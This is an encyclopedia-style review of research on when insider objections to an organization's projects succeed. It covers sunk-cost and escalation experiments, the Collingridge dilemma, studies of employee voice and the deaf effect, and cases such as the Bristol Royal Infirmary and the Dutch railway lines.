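# Timing of insider objections relative to an organization's commitment to a project

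## What counts as objecting before or after a commitment

People who work for an organization sometimes oppose one of its projects or warn that the project is dangerous, as engineers have done over spacecraft and software developers over military contracts. Many people believe such an objection is much more likely to succeed if insiders raise it before the organization has money, contracts or public promises at stake. Anyone who believes this has a reason to speak up on weak evidence instead of waiting for better evidence.

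Objecting before a commitment has not obviously worked better than objecting after one. Scientists in Chicago failed to prevent a surprise atomic attack on Japan when they objected in June 1945, after the United States had built its bomb factories. Advisers also failed to stop the hydrogen bomb, although they objected in October 1949, before President Truman had decided whether to pursue it.

Management researchers use the word "voice" for employees raising concerns with people who can act on them. In *Applying a Lens of Temporality to Better Understand Voice About Unethical Behaviour*, Brooks, Richmond and Blenkinsopp (2023) come close to the common belief. They write that in most large scandals the wrongdoing started small, a few employees spoke up, and managers ignored them, and that acting then would have dealt with the problem while it was still manageable. This is a claim about how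 much good an early objection could do if someone heeded it. They are pessimistic about the chance of that happening, because they think voice is hardest when it is most needed, since managers do not yet see a problem. Their examples also come from scandals. Where managers listened early, there was usually no scandal and no inquiry, so many early successes are probably missing from the record.

### Insiders and what they can win

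An insider is someone who works for the organization or formally advises it. The nearest definition in the research literature is of whistleblowing, which Brooks and colleagues, following Near and Miceli, describe as "organisational members" disclosing perceived wrongdoing to authorities who can take action. Formal advisers count as insiders because governments often get technical judgement from part-time committees, whose members see the plans and can present their objections to the person deciding. An engineer employed by a contractor is an insider of the contractor. Outside campaigners, journalists and regulators are not insiders, even when they work from the same facts.

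Almost all employees who go to an outside authority have already raised the matter internally, according to research by Vandekerckhove and Phillips that Brooks and colleagues cite. An employee who leaks to the press a month before launch may therefore have first objected years earlier.

Objectors succeed most fully when the project stops, and less fully when the organization delays or alters it. These outcomes count as success only if the change is the kind the objectors asked for and their objecting was at least part of the reason for it. An objection that is only recorded in the minutes is not a success. A group that wanted cancellation and got a six-month delay has partly succeeded. This complicates comparisons because people who object late may ask for less, knowing that cancellation is out of reach, and can then look more successful than early objectors who asked for cancellation.

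An objection's grade also depends on when one assesses it. More than 30 children undergoing heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital, died between 1981 and 1995. Staff had begun raising concerns by 1986 and made more than 100 formal complaints over the next nine years. In 1990 an observer would have graded the objections made by then "only recorded". But in 1995 the hospital halted the operations, after a child died in a procedure that everyone involved except the two surgeons had resisted.

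### The sequence of commitment points

A commitment point is an event after which stopping costs the organization more. Large projects tend to pass through them in roughly this order:

| Commitment point | What makes stopping more costly from then on |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The sponsor's reputation is at stake, and rival options start to drop off the agenda |
| Funding | The organization spends money it cannot get back and hires staff who depend on the budget |
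| Contract | Suppliers or customers can claim cancellation fees |
| Public announcement | Stopping means an open reversal and some loss of credibility |
| Construction | Most of the money goes into plant or software with little value elsewhere |
| Readiness | Little remains to pay, and the benefits are close |
| Use | Customers, jobs and other systems come to depend on the result |

The steps that commit an organization to a project have no fixed order. A minister can announce a railway before parliament has voted any money for it, and a company can sign a customer before it has a product. "Early" and "late" therefore mean little unless the writer says which step they refer to, and discussions of timing often don't. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that even David Collingridge, whose work on controlling technology is discussed below, was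 not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".

The possible dates of a commitment can be years apart, as they were for two Dutch railways. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance*, studied the Betuweroute, a freight line of about 160 kilometres running inland from the port of Rotterdam, and HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed link to Brussels and Paris. The formal decision to build both lines came in 1996, but the researchers place the "real" decision in 1992, when a national planning procedure began for each line and withdrawal stopped being an option. The Betuweroute's cost overrun was 12.7% measured against the 1996 estimate and 64.6% measured against the 1992 estimate. For HSL-South, the overruns were 110% and about 404%.

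A Dutch civil servant who objected to the Betuweroute in 1994, when a commission was reviewing whether the country needed the line, would have objected two years before the formal decision. But if the commitment is dated by the planning procedure, the objection came two years too late. The official committee that later investigated the Betuweroute and another line concluded that the procedure made the decision harder to reverse, "exactly as the Cabinet had intended". Some details stayed open, such as whether to cross one canal by bridge or by tunnel, so an objector who asked only for an alteration had more time than one who wanted the line cancelled.

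Cantarelli and colleagues identify the real decision in hindsight, as the moment after which nobody could reverse the project. If "late" means "after that moment", late objections fail by definition, so the claim about timing is true but useless. A fair test needs a commitment point that one can date without knowing how the project turned out, such as a budget vote or a signature.

### Why the date might matter

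If early objections do succeed more often, one possible cause is the sunk-cost effect, a bias in the people who decide. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered, so a manager comparing future costs with future benefits should ignore it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that people are instead more willing to continue an endeavour once they have invested in it, apparently because they do not want to look wasteful. Strictly, the term "sunk-cost effect" applies only where the future costs and benefits are the same with and without the earlier spending.

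Escalation of commitment, a related failure, means continuing or increasing an investment after signs that it is failing. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, restrict the term to cases where objective evidence shows that going on is unwise, since putting more money into a struggling project is often the right decision. According to them, people who chose a project escalate because they want to justify the choice to themselves, notice favourable evidence more than unfavourable, and fear that a reversal will look weak to others. Objecting early has the advantage that no one yet has a choice to defend.

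Timing could also matter to managers with no bias at all, because stopping has real costs. Call the project's benefit B, its full cost C, the amount already spent S and the cost of cancelling K, and let H be the harm the objectors expect. An unbiased manager who accepts their estimate should stop when

H > B − (C − S) + K.

Suppose a project's benefit is 120 million and its full cost is 100 million. Before any spending, objectors need to show an expected harm of more than 20 million. Later, the organization has spent 70 million and signed a contract with a cancellation fee of 10 million. Only 30 million remains to be paid, and finishing avoids the fee, so objectors now need to show a harm of more than 100 million. This threshold is five times higher, even though nobody has reasoned badly. If the organization could sell the half-built plant for 20 million, the threshold would fall to 80 million.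 The sunk-cost effect, where it exists, is any additional reluctance to cancel beyond what these figures justify.

Lock-in here means that contracts, dependants or lost alternatives make a project hard to stop, whatever its managers believe. Cantarelli and colleagues instead use the word for over-commitment by decision-makers. It seems better to keep the two meanings separate, because a manager can end her over-commitment by changing her mind, but her organization may still owe a cancellation fee.

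Lost alternatives should be considered separately, because they can disappear without anyone spending much. Suppose that, in the example, a rival design worth 15 million after its own costs was available at the start. Stopping then would have meant switching to the rival, and a harm of just over 5 million would have justified the switch. That option is gone once the rival team has dispersed. On the Betuweroute, the planners never fully considered carrying more freight on inland waterways, and other options came up too late to add anything to the debate. The loss of good options matters, rather than the total number of options, since every decision closes some options and opens others, as Croy (1996) points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.

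These causes have different implications. If bias is the problem, a new manager with no stake in the original choice should be more willing to stop, and Kelly and Milkman report that turnover among bank executives predicted a retreat from problem loans. If the costs of stopping are real, a new manager faces the same costs as the old one, and a cheaper exit clause would help more. If the alternatives are gone, it would have helped to keep one available.

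### The Collingridge dilemma

The considerations so far favour objecting early. The main one against it comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they foresee the harm while they can still change the technology, which is rarely possible. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

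His example was the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were clear, but the car had become "entrenched", meaning that other technologies had grown to depend on it and changing one required changing many.

Collingridge was writing about whole societies, but a similar tension exists inside an organization. Suppose the project above has no rival design. At the start, the objectors can make a case for a 10% chance of a harm worth 150 million. The expected harm is 15 million, which is under the bar of 20 million, so an unbiased manager goes ahead. Two years later, test results have raised the chance to 80%. The expected harm is now 120 million, which is over the much higher bar of 100 million, so the same manager stops. The late objection succeeds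 after the early one failed purely because the evidence improved faster than the cost of stopping grew.

At Bristol, all the complaints came after the hospital was designated a children's heart centre in the early 1980s, so they were late if the designation counts as the commitment. When the first complaints came in, the surgeons could say that their patients were unusually complex cases and that the unit was still learning. This became harder to maintain in 1989, when a pathologist reported that 29 of 76 post-mortem examinations listed anomalies and surgical flaws that had contributed to the death. According to Brooks and colleagues, such reports accumulated until nobody could explain them away, but that took six more years. One reason they give is that some of the hospital's leaders had helped to make the designation and did not want to hear that they had been wrong.

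How severe the dilemma is depends on the kind of risk. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* looks back over some forty years of regulation, focusing mostly on environmental and safety hazards. It finds the tension real but much less disabling than its starkest version implies. A new technology can carry a familiar hazard. For example, if a novel factory process gives off a known pollutant, chemists can work out the danger before anyone builds the factory. Croy makes a similar point by comparing the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose effects were far easier to forecast. An insider who recognizes a familiar way for things to go wrong may thus have strong evidence at the proposal stage.

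Sometimes the evidence exists early but no single person has it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) criticizes the dilemma for naming a timing problem without explaining why the knowledge is missing, and argues that the knowledge needed to act is scattered among many people. Employees are better placed than the public to combine it, though one employee objecting alone may know only a small part.

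Writers on AI regulation still use Collingridge's dilemma to think about when to act, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) does in reviewing a book on the global governance of AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues against fatalistic readings of the dilemma, noting that Collingridge did not regard it as insurmountable. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that this favours small units and low fixed costs over large, capital-intensive schemes. They also note that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

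Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early in a project nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. The mistakes flexibility guards against may turn out to be trivial or rare. He thinks choosing the less flexible path can be at least as reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon or a rush to be first to market.

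## Experiments on sunk costs and nearness to completion

If late objections fail because of bias, people who have already spent money on a project should be more willing to continue it than people who have spent nothing but face the same future costs and benefits. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, usually by giving students a hypothetical business decision.

### Responsibility for the first choice

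In 1976 the organizational psychologist Barry Staw published the experiment that started this line of research. He asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company with falling profits and two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Half the students chose which division would get an extra $10 million for product development. The rest read that a previous finance chief had already chosen. Staw then showed them the next five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the divisions.

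Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the failing division $13.07 million on average, compared with $9.43 million from students who had inherited the same failure from a predecessor. When the chosen division had done well, it got $9.18 million from students who had picked it and $8.35 million from students who had not. The company had spent the same $10 million in every version, so the sunk cost alone cannot explain why people gave so much more to their own failures. Staw argued that people responsible for a failure invest more in it to show that they were right all along. If he was right, the effect of an objection depends on who receives it as well as when.

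Some attempts to repeat the result have succeeded and others have failed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only participants who had made a bad choice themselves, and found no escalation. Some personality types cut the failing division's share, and the others split the money about evenly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 1.5 times as many participants as in the original. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice.

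Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues changed this one detail, leaving the justification out because writing it could have effects of its own. If the writing produced part of Staw's result, defending a project may commit a manager to it more than approving it does.

Two more recent replication attempts partly succeeded. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support. Personal responsibility probably makes some people escalate some of the time, but an objector can't assume that it will.

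### The unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer varied how much a company had already spent. They asked students whether an airline company should put money into developing a plane that radar cannot detect, when another firm had just begun selling one that was faster and far more economical. In some versions the company had nearly finished a $10 million project, while in others an employee had only just suggested it. Each student saw only one version.

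| What the student read | Said "invest" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You are president, and the $10 million project is 90% complete | 41 of 48 | 85% |
| You are president, and an employee suggests a new $1 million project | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| You are president, and an employee suggests a new $10 million project | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| Acme Airlines has a $10 million project that is 90% complete | 37 of 58 | 64% |
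| An employee of Acme Airlines suggests a new $1 million project | 2 of 37 | 5% |

The students were less inclined to finish the plane when the company belonged to someone else, though a clear majority still would have. This fits Staw's idea about responsibility, but Arkes and Blumer found no such difference in another scenario and drew no firm conclusion.

Arkes and Blumer also asked 158 other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41 out of 100 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the newly proposed one, although the rival's plane was better by the same margin in both cases. They could not tell whether optimism made people continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Either would be bad for late objectors, because the managers they need to persuade may have come to rate the project more highly than a newcomer would.

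The aircraft scenarios are weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect than they appear from the percentages, because the versions differ in future costs and benefits. Finishing the old project costs $1 million and yields a $10 million plane. The new $1 million project costs the same but might yield a cheap and inferior plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and added the version with a new $10 million project, but in that version the company has ten times as much left to pay.

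Someone with no bias could therefore give the majority answer every time. Suppose a $10 million plane would still earn $3 million despite the competition, and a $1 million plane would earn $500,000. Finishing the old project would then gain $2 million, starting the small new one would lose $500,000, and starting the large new one would lose $7 million.

Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that their more complicated stories allow other explanations, and they rely more on simpler ones. In one, they asked 61 students to imagine having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, with no refunds, and expecting to enjoy the $50 trip more. 54% still chose the $100 trip. Both trips were already paid for, so only the past price favoured the more expensive one.

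They also ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where they randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. This difference is modest, and it is statistically significant by the usual standard only if its direction is assumed in advance. It disappeared over the last five plays.

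Learning about sunk costs did not seem to help. When Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to economics students who had covered the idea that semester, 33% chose the expensive trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics. An objector who explains the fallacy to a project's managers may be telling them something they already know.

Arkes and Blumer tested whether people make such choices because they dislike looking wasteful. They asked another group to imagine cooking two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* (2025), Zhu and Feldman repeated three studies by Arkes on the same general idea with 659 people and reproduced the results of two. If avoiding waste is the motive, objectors might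 do better to talk about the money that stopping would save than to call the earlier spending a mistake.

### Nearness to completion

In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued against terminating the project because $1.1 billion had already been spent on it. Senator Sasser also appealed to how nearly finished it was, saying that stopping "at this late stage of development" would waste the funds already invested. Money spent and nearness to completion are different reasons to continue, but they usually occur together because a project gets closer to completion as its budget is spent.

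Early experiments also failed to separate sunk costs from nearness to completion. In 1990 Howard Garland found that people's willingness to keep funding a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But a participant who reads that a company has spent nine tenths of the budget will naturally assume that the work is about nine tenths done. Arkes and Blumer's experiment has the same ambiguity because it described the aircraft as "90% completed".

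In 1993 Donald Conlon and Garland separated the two effects by comparing the influence of information about spending with that of information about progress. Progress, rather than spending, seemed to drive people to continue. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found that nearness to completion strongly affected participants' intentions to invest, and they saw no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. Boehne and Paese (2000) studied decisions about whether to complete or terminate an unfinished project, and likewise found that nearness to completion mattered and that the amount already spent had little effect.

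The finding is not limited to undergraduates, because it also covers bank managers, who decide for a living whether to keep funding things. It also changes the advice for objectors. If money already spent makes managers stubborn, objecting becomes harder from the first large payment onwards. If nearness to completion makes them stubborn, a project that has used up its whole budget but is only half built should still be fairly easy to stop, while a cheap project a week from launch should be hard to stop. Readiness, rather than funding, would then be the commitment point that matters most. Objectors would also have a reason to question claims that a project is "almost done", because these may protect it more than the money already spent does.

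Nearness to completion can also be a good reason to continue, because it usually means that less remains to be paid. It is a bias only when it sways people more than the lower remaining cost justifies. If two projects have equal benefits and risks and each needs another $10 million, an unbiased manager would treat them alike, even if one is 90% complete and the other 50%. A preference for finishing the 90% project would be a completion effect in the strict sense. Participants who read only that a project is 90% complete may favor continuing because they reasonably infer that little spending remains.

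Biologists have met the same puzzle in animals. Savannah sparrows defend their nests more fiercely as hatching approaches. This could reflect past investment, but *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* explains that eggs close to hatching also need less further care than a new brood would. Maestripieri and Alleva separated the two explanations in 1991 by removing four pups from some mouse litters of eight shortly before a male intruded. The mothers had been raising eight pups for eight days, yet they defended the remaining four no more vigorously than mothers who had only ever had four. Their defense therefore depended on what they stood to lose rather than on their past investment.

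### Pooled results and a test with real money

In their meta-analysis, *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 results according to their summary, or 100 according to their results table. The average difference between people with high and low sunk costs was 0.50 standard deviations, which they call moderate.

Roth and colleagues separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about continuing an unfinished project, the kind that matters to objectors. For unfinished projects, the average effect across 62 results was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.62. Because researchers tend not to publish experiments that find nothing, they also calculated that it would take about 75 missing null results to lower this average to 0.2, more than the number of results they had.

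They also checked whether each study had controlled for other influences that vary along with the spending. If those influences produced the whole effect, studies that didn't control for them should show larger effects. Among studies of unfinished projects, those without such controls showed somewhat smaller effects, although the difference could be due to chance. This counts a little against Garland and Conlon's view that sunk costs have no influence of their own. Perhaps both spending and nearness to completion matter, and their relative weight depends on what the participants know about the project.

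People felt less bound to use a ticket the longer ago they had paid for it, much like Arkes and Blumer's theatregoers. But with unfinished projects, the sunk-cost effect was larger when a long time separated the first investment from the next decision. So objectors probably can't rely on managers to forget what they have spent.

Individual results vary widely, and some contradict the sunk-cost effect. In a treasure-hunt game that Friedman and colleagues designed in 2007, most players deciding whether to keep digging on an island ignored what they had paid to sail there. In a 1990 study of oil exploration, Garland and colleagues found no sunk-cost effect among petroleum geologists, who could treat money lost on dry wells as evidence about the next well. Across all the studies of unfinished projects, effects were smaller among non-students than among students, but the difference was not reliable.

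Escalation has causes besides sunk costs. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the many causes that researchers had proposed over some 35 years, including managers protecting their image, conflicts between managers' interests and their employers', and a lack of information or alternatives. Managers who lack information may welcome an objection that supplies it, but those protecting their image may resist the same objection however early it comes.

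Most of this research uses invented scenarios, which leaves open whether people behave the same way when they could lose money. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) tested this on 528 Americans recruited online. One group counted letters in five blocks of Latin text, with a minute for each. Those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. The researchers then unexpectedly offered to swap it for free for a ticket with a 20% chance of winning the same prize.

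Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 62 (23%) kept it. Some of them may have kept it just because they already owned it, so the researchers gave the worse ticket to another 197 people who had done no work for it. Of these, 14 (7%) kept it. Another 25 people chose between the two tickets without owning either, and none took the worse one. Having worked for the ticket therefore raised the share who kept it by 16 percentage points.

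There was no project left to finish, so nearness to completion cannot explain the result. The mistake cost people $1 on average, a quarter of their $4 fee for taking part. Still, more than three quarters of those who had worked for the ticket gave it up once something better was available, so their attachment was much weaker than the aircraft scenarios suggest.

Some evidence conflicts with even this result. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, whose participants showed a sunk-cost effect when they answered hypothetical questions and the reverse when they made actual choices. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that researchers still dispute whether mental effort, as opposed to money, produces sunk-cost effects at all, because attempts to replicate an earlier finding failed. On balance, the sunk-cost effect seems to be real but moderate, and whether it appears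 depends on the details of the decision.

### A rational decision to continue

Late objections can fail even when nobody is biased, as the earlier example of a project with a cancellation fee showed. A simpler case shows where the right decision changes. Suppose a project is worth 110 and costs 100, and an insider then shows that it will also cause an undisputed harm of 40. If the organization has spent nothing, going ahead is worth 110 − 100 − 40 = −30, so it should stop.

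If it has already spent S and can cancel without a fee, continuing is worth

110 − (100 − S) − 40 = S − 30.

This becomes positive once the organization has spent more than 30, because the remaining cost is then below 70.

| Already spent | Left to pay | Value of continuing despite a harm of 40 | Harm that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −30 | more than 10 |
| 20 | 80 | −10 | more than 30 |
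| 30 | 70 | 0 | more than 40 |
| 60 | 40 | +30 | more than 70 |
| 90 | 10 | +60 | more than 100 |

An organization that learns of the harm after spending 60 should never have started the project. If it finishes, it ends up 30 worse off than if it had done nothing, but if it stops, it ends up 60 worse off. So the manager makes no mistake by overruling the objector, even though the objector is right about the project.

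A sunk-cost effect would lower the turning point. Suppose the manager dislikes waste so much that abandoning the project feels like an extra loss equal to a quarter of the money spent. She will continue when S − 30 + 0.25S is above zero, which happens once S passes 24. An objection raised when the organization has spent 27 therefore fails because of bias, but one raised at 60 would have failed with an unbiased manager too. A run of failed late objections is poor evidence of bias unless one also knows how much remained to be paid.

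Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted plants under construction before the industry's opponents found out. By the time opponents challenged the licence, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which it would be if the concrete mattered only because someone had paid for it. But a half-built plant is also cheaper to finish than a new one is to build, so a company that starts quickly can weaken its opponents' case even if nobody is swayed by sunk costs.

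Past spending can also be evidence about the future. McAfee and colleagues, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, point out that a larger investment usually means success is closer. But heavy spending on a project that still isn't finished can equally suggest that it will need much more. Past spending carries no information only if the next million has the same chance of completing the work regardless of how much was spent before.

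Late objectors can use this. Suppose the project above has spent 60 and its managers believe that finishing it will cost another 40. If the insider can show that the true figure is 80, then continuing, with the harm of 40 included, is worth 110 − 80 − 40 = −10, and the project should stop. Neither the harm nor the overrun would be enough by itself to justify stopping.

### The missing objector

Nobody objects in any of these experiments. The only employee in Arkes and Blumer's airline story suggests the project. The participant usually decides alone, and the experimenter supplies the bad news. The researchers measured how much people would invest or whether they would continue, but not whether a dissenter gets a project stopped.

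To stop a real project, an objection has to reach someone with the power to act on it, and that person has to believe it. Early objectors also tend to have weaker evidence than late ones, whereas Arkes and Blumer made the rival plane equally superior in both versions. Organizational and political forces that no questionnaire reproduces can also keep a project going, as they did at the Shoreham nuclear plant.

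Even taken at face value, the average effect for unfinished projects is moderate, and it might change many decisions in close cases but hardly any when the objection is strong. Suppose that willingness to continue follows a bell curve and that past spending shifts the whole curve by 0.44 standard deviations. If half of managers would continue despite the objection without any sunk cost, about 67% would continue with one. If the objection is so strong that only 2% would continue without a sunk cost, about 5% would continue with one.

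Schmidt's (1996) doctoral dissertation on new products came a little closer to an objector's situation. He gave 285 business people decisions at three stages of a project and varied the credibility of their information source. But he again measured the participant's commitment to the project, and an information source does not argue back or ask for a particular change. A direct test would randomly assign whether a colleague raises the same objection before or after the money is spent, and then count how often the project stops. Studies of voice do put a speaker in front of a manager, but they usually measure how the manager judges the speaker.

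## Studies of how managers receive early and late objections

A few researchers have tested whether people judge an employee differently depending on when the employee speaks up. The closest study to a test of early and late objections is *Effects of Message, Source, and Context on Evaluations of Employee Voice Behavior* (Whiting and colleagues, 2012). In three laboratory studies, participants rated the job performance of an employee who had recommended a change at work. The researchers varied when the employee spoke, the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, whether the employee offered a solution, whether the message was framed positively or negatively, and whether the workplace encouraged speaking up.

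### Ratings of people who speak early

Participants saw early comments as more constructive than late ones. Most of the effects on performance ratings were indirect, arising because participants found a comment more constructive, liked the speaker more, or believed more strongly that the speaker meant to help. Rosen writes in *Encouraging Voice Over Time* that speaking early in a project's life cycle has an advantage because the idea may still be usable. However, a young project may already be under contract, so its stage in the life cycle is only a rough guide to whether the organization has committed to it.

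Whiting and colleagues used ratings of the speaker as their final outcome, so their studies cannot show whether early objections change what an organization does. A manager may admire an employee for raising a problem promptly and still carry on with the project. She may also resent an employee who embarrasses her a week before launch and give him a poor review, but postpone the launch because he was right.

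It is also unclear whether the ratings represent a manager's view. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, a review of research on what happens after employees speak up, point out that the participants were students told to imagine they were recently hired employees. They may have judged the speaker as a colleague would. A new colleague has neither a budget to defend nor a reputation tied to the project, and these are two of the main reasons to expect managers to resist late objections.

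Rosen's explanation is that early comments get better ratings because people can still use them. This fits suggestions better than demands to stop. A proposal to change a component is of little use once the factory has made it, but an organization can still act on a warning that the finished product will injure people, even the day before launch. If Rosen is right, the advantage of speaking early may be smaller for objectors who want the project cancelled.

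In a 2019 study that Nieberle and Fladerer describe, Lee and Farh found another advantage of speaking early. Team members seemed more influential to their co-workers when they spoke up while the team was generating ideas rather than carrying them out. They also seemed more influential when few others were speaking up. But Lee and Farh, too, measured how colleagues saw the speaker.

### How rarely researchers vary the timing

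Nieberle and Fladerer screened about 5,000 articles and kept 163, which contained 238 relevant studies. They cite only a handful of findings about when people spoke. Most experiments present a single instance of someone speaking up, and most field studies survey employees or managers once. A single survey cannot show whether the same objection would have done better a year earlier. The few studies that followed people over time looked only at how speaking up affected the speaker's feelings.

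Much of this research also measures whether managers "endorse" an employee's comments rather than whether they change a decision. Researchers usually use a scale that Ethan Burris published in 2012. Managers report whether they agree with the comments, find them valuable and think the organization should implement them, and how likely they are to support the comments and pass them on to their own supervisors. A manager could score highly on every item and still leave the project unchanged. Nieberle and Fladerer propose a narrower scale about putting the comments into practice, but it would still record what managers say they will do.

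Most studies are about suggestions for improvement, which researchers call promotive voice. Objections are usually warnings about harm, which researchers call prohibitive voice. Managers are more likely to endorse promotive voice, so these studies may overestimate how often managers endorse objections.

People who raise a warning are often advised to offer a solution with it. Whiting and colleagues found that people liked speakers more when they did this, but a 2022 study by Burris and colleagues found that managers responded less well to messages that mixed concerns with suggestions, because such messages took more effort to process. Someone who thinks a weapon should not exist may also have no better version of it to offer.

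Researchers have found that managers are more likely to endorse ideas that are important and take little effort to implement. The research did not test timing, but dropping a project usually takes less effort before the organization has hired staff and signed contracts, so the finding suggests that early objectors have an advantage.

Whether the manager already has a plan may also matter. In a typical experiment, a manager proposes a course of action and an employee then criticizes it and recommends another. Managers often see this as a threat. Nieberle and Fladerer suspect that this may be because the employee is contradicting the manager as well as discussing the task. An employee who raises the same problem before the manager has proposed anything does not contradict the manager. If this explains the threat, the proposal is an important commitment point even though it takes almost no resources.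 But these experiments usually begin after the manager has made a proposal, so they do not compare objections made before and after it.

### Warnings before managers are looking for them

Brooks and colleagues make the strongest argument that early objections go badly, in a theoretical paper with no new measurements. In their account, employees become aware of a problem at T0 and speak up at T1, and the organization acts at T2. At Bristol, about nine years passed between the first concerns and the end of the operations.

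At T1, speaking up is most needed but, in their view, also hardest and least effective. This is partly because evidence is thin and partly because of how managers divide their attention. Senior managers tend to follow long-term trends and broad measures, in which one worrying incident hardly shows. In a bureaucratic organization with fixed schedules and targets, managers deal first with serious underperformance, so a problem that has not yet affected any target can wait indefinitely.

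Young companies have fewer schedules of this kind and tend to deal with problems as they arise. Brooks and colleagues think this could lead young companies to act on misconduct sooner. But they add that a startup may put survival and growth ahead of ethics, and give the blood-testing company Theranos as an example.

Time can help an objector even when little new evidence arrives. One chief executive told Blenkinsopp about a firm with a near-monopoly in its area, where staff had warned that customers were complaining. Management replied that it already knew this from its poor satisfaction scores. The staff were right, but the chief executive did not understand that customers had come to hate the company until meeting an irate one.

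This argument seems plausible but would be hard to test. As Brooks and colleagues acknowledge, researchers would have to be inside an organization before anyone knew that something was wrong. To study the period between T1 and T2, they would need managers to let them in before deciding whether the complaint had merit. Researchers therefore usually learn about such cases afterwards, when the people involved already know who was right.

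Some evidence suggests that early objections are rare, but this doesn't establish whether they fail. Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, report that employees are less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats, which are complex, unpredictable and unprecedented, because they feel overwhelmed and leave the judgement to their leaders. If a danger is most ambiguous at the start of a project, many employees who might have objected early will say nothing, and their managers may take the silence to mean that all is well.

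Brooks and colleagues' pessimism may be consistent with Whiting and colleagues' results. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give the early and late speakers the same message, but in a real organization the late speaker usually has better evidence. People could therefore prefer to hear any given message early and still respond better to late objections overall.

### The deaf effect

Cuellar notes in *Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* that failing software projects usually give ample warning, which managers frequently ignore. Information systems researchers use the term "deaf effect" for cases where a manager fails to hear, ignores, or overrules bad news about a project and continues on a failing course. They offer it as one reason commitment to failing projects escalates for so long.

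*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants tended to ignore bad news when they did not find the person reporting it credible, or when reporting it was not part of that person's job. Both conditions worked by changing how relevant the message seemed and how much risk participants saw in continuing. Men saw less risk than women did and were more willing to take it, so they were more likely to ignore the warning.

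Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that managers were also more likely to disregard bad news when they had an illusion of control over the project or saw their workplace as highly politicized.

All these factors concern the messenger, the manager or the setting rather than the stage of the project. They suggest that managers may heed a late objection from an auditor whose job is to report problems, even after ignoring an early one from a programmer. An organization could make early objections more effective by giving someone the job of raising them before it signs a contract.

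Some of the factors may change as a project goes on. Managers are more likely to ignore a warning when they think the risk of failure is low, and at the start there may be no missed deadlines or failed tests to suggest otherwise. That would favour late objectors. But if managers grow more optimistic as a project nears completion, as Arkes and Blumer's aircraft experiment suggests, they may stop heeding warnings just as the evidence for them gets stronger.

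In *The Deaf Effect Response to Whistle-Blowing* (2006), Cuellar, Keil and Johnson based their account of the deaf effect on Marcia Miceli and Janet Near's theory of effective whistleblowing. Miceli and Near count whistleblowing as effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. This is a higher standard than a good performance rating, which doesn't require anything to change. The definition includes the delay between the report and the result, but not how far the wrongdoing had gone when someone reported it.

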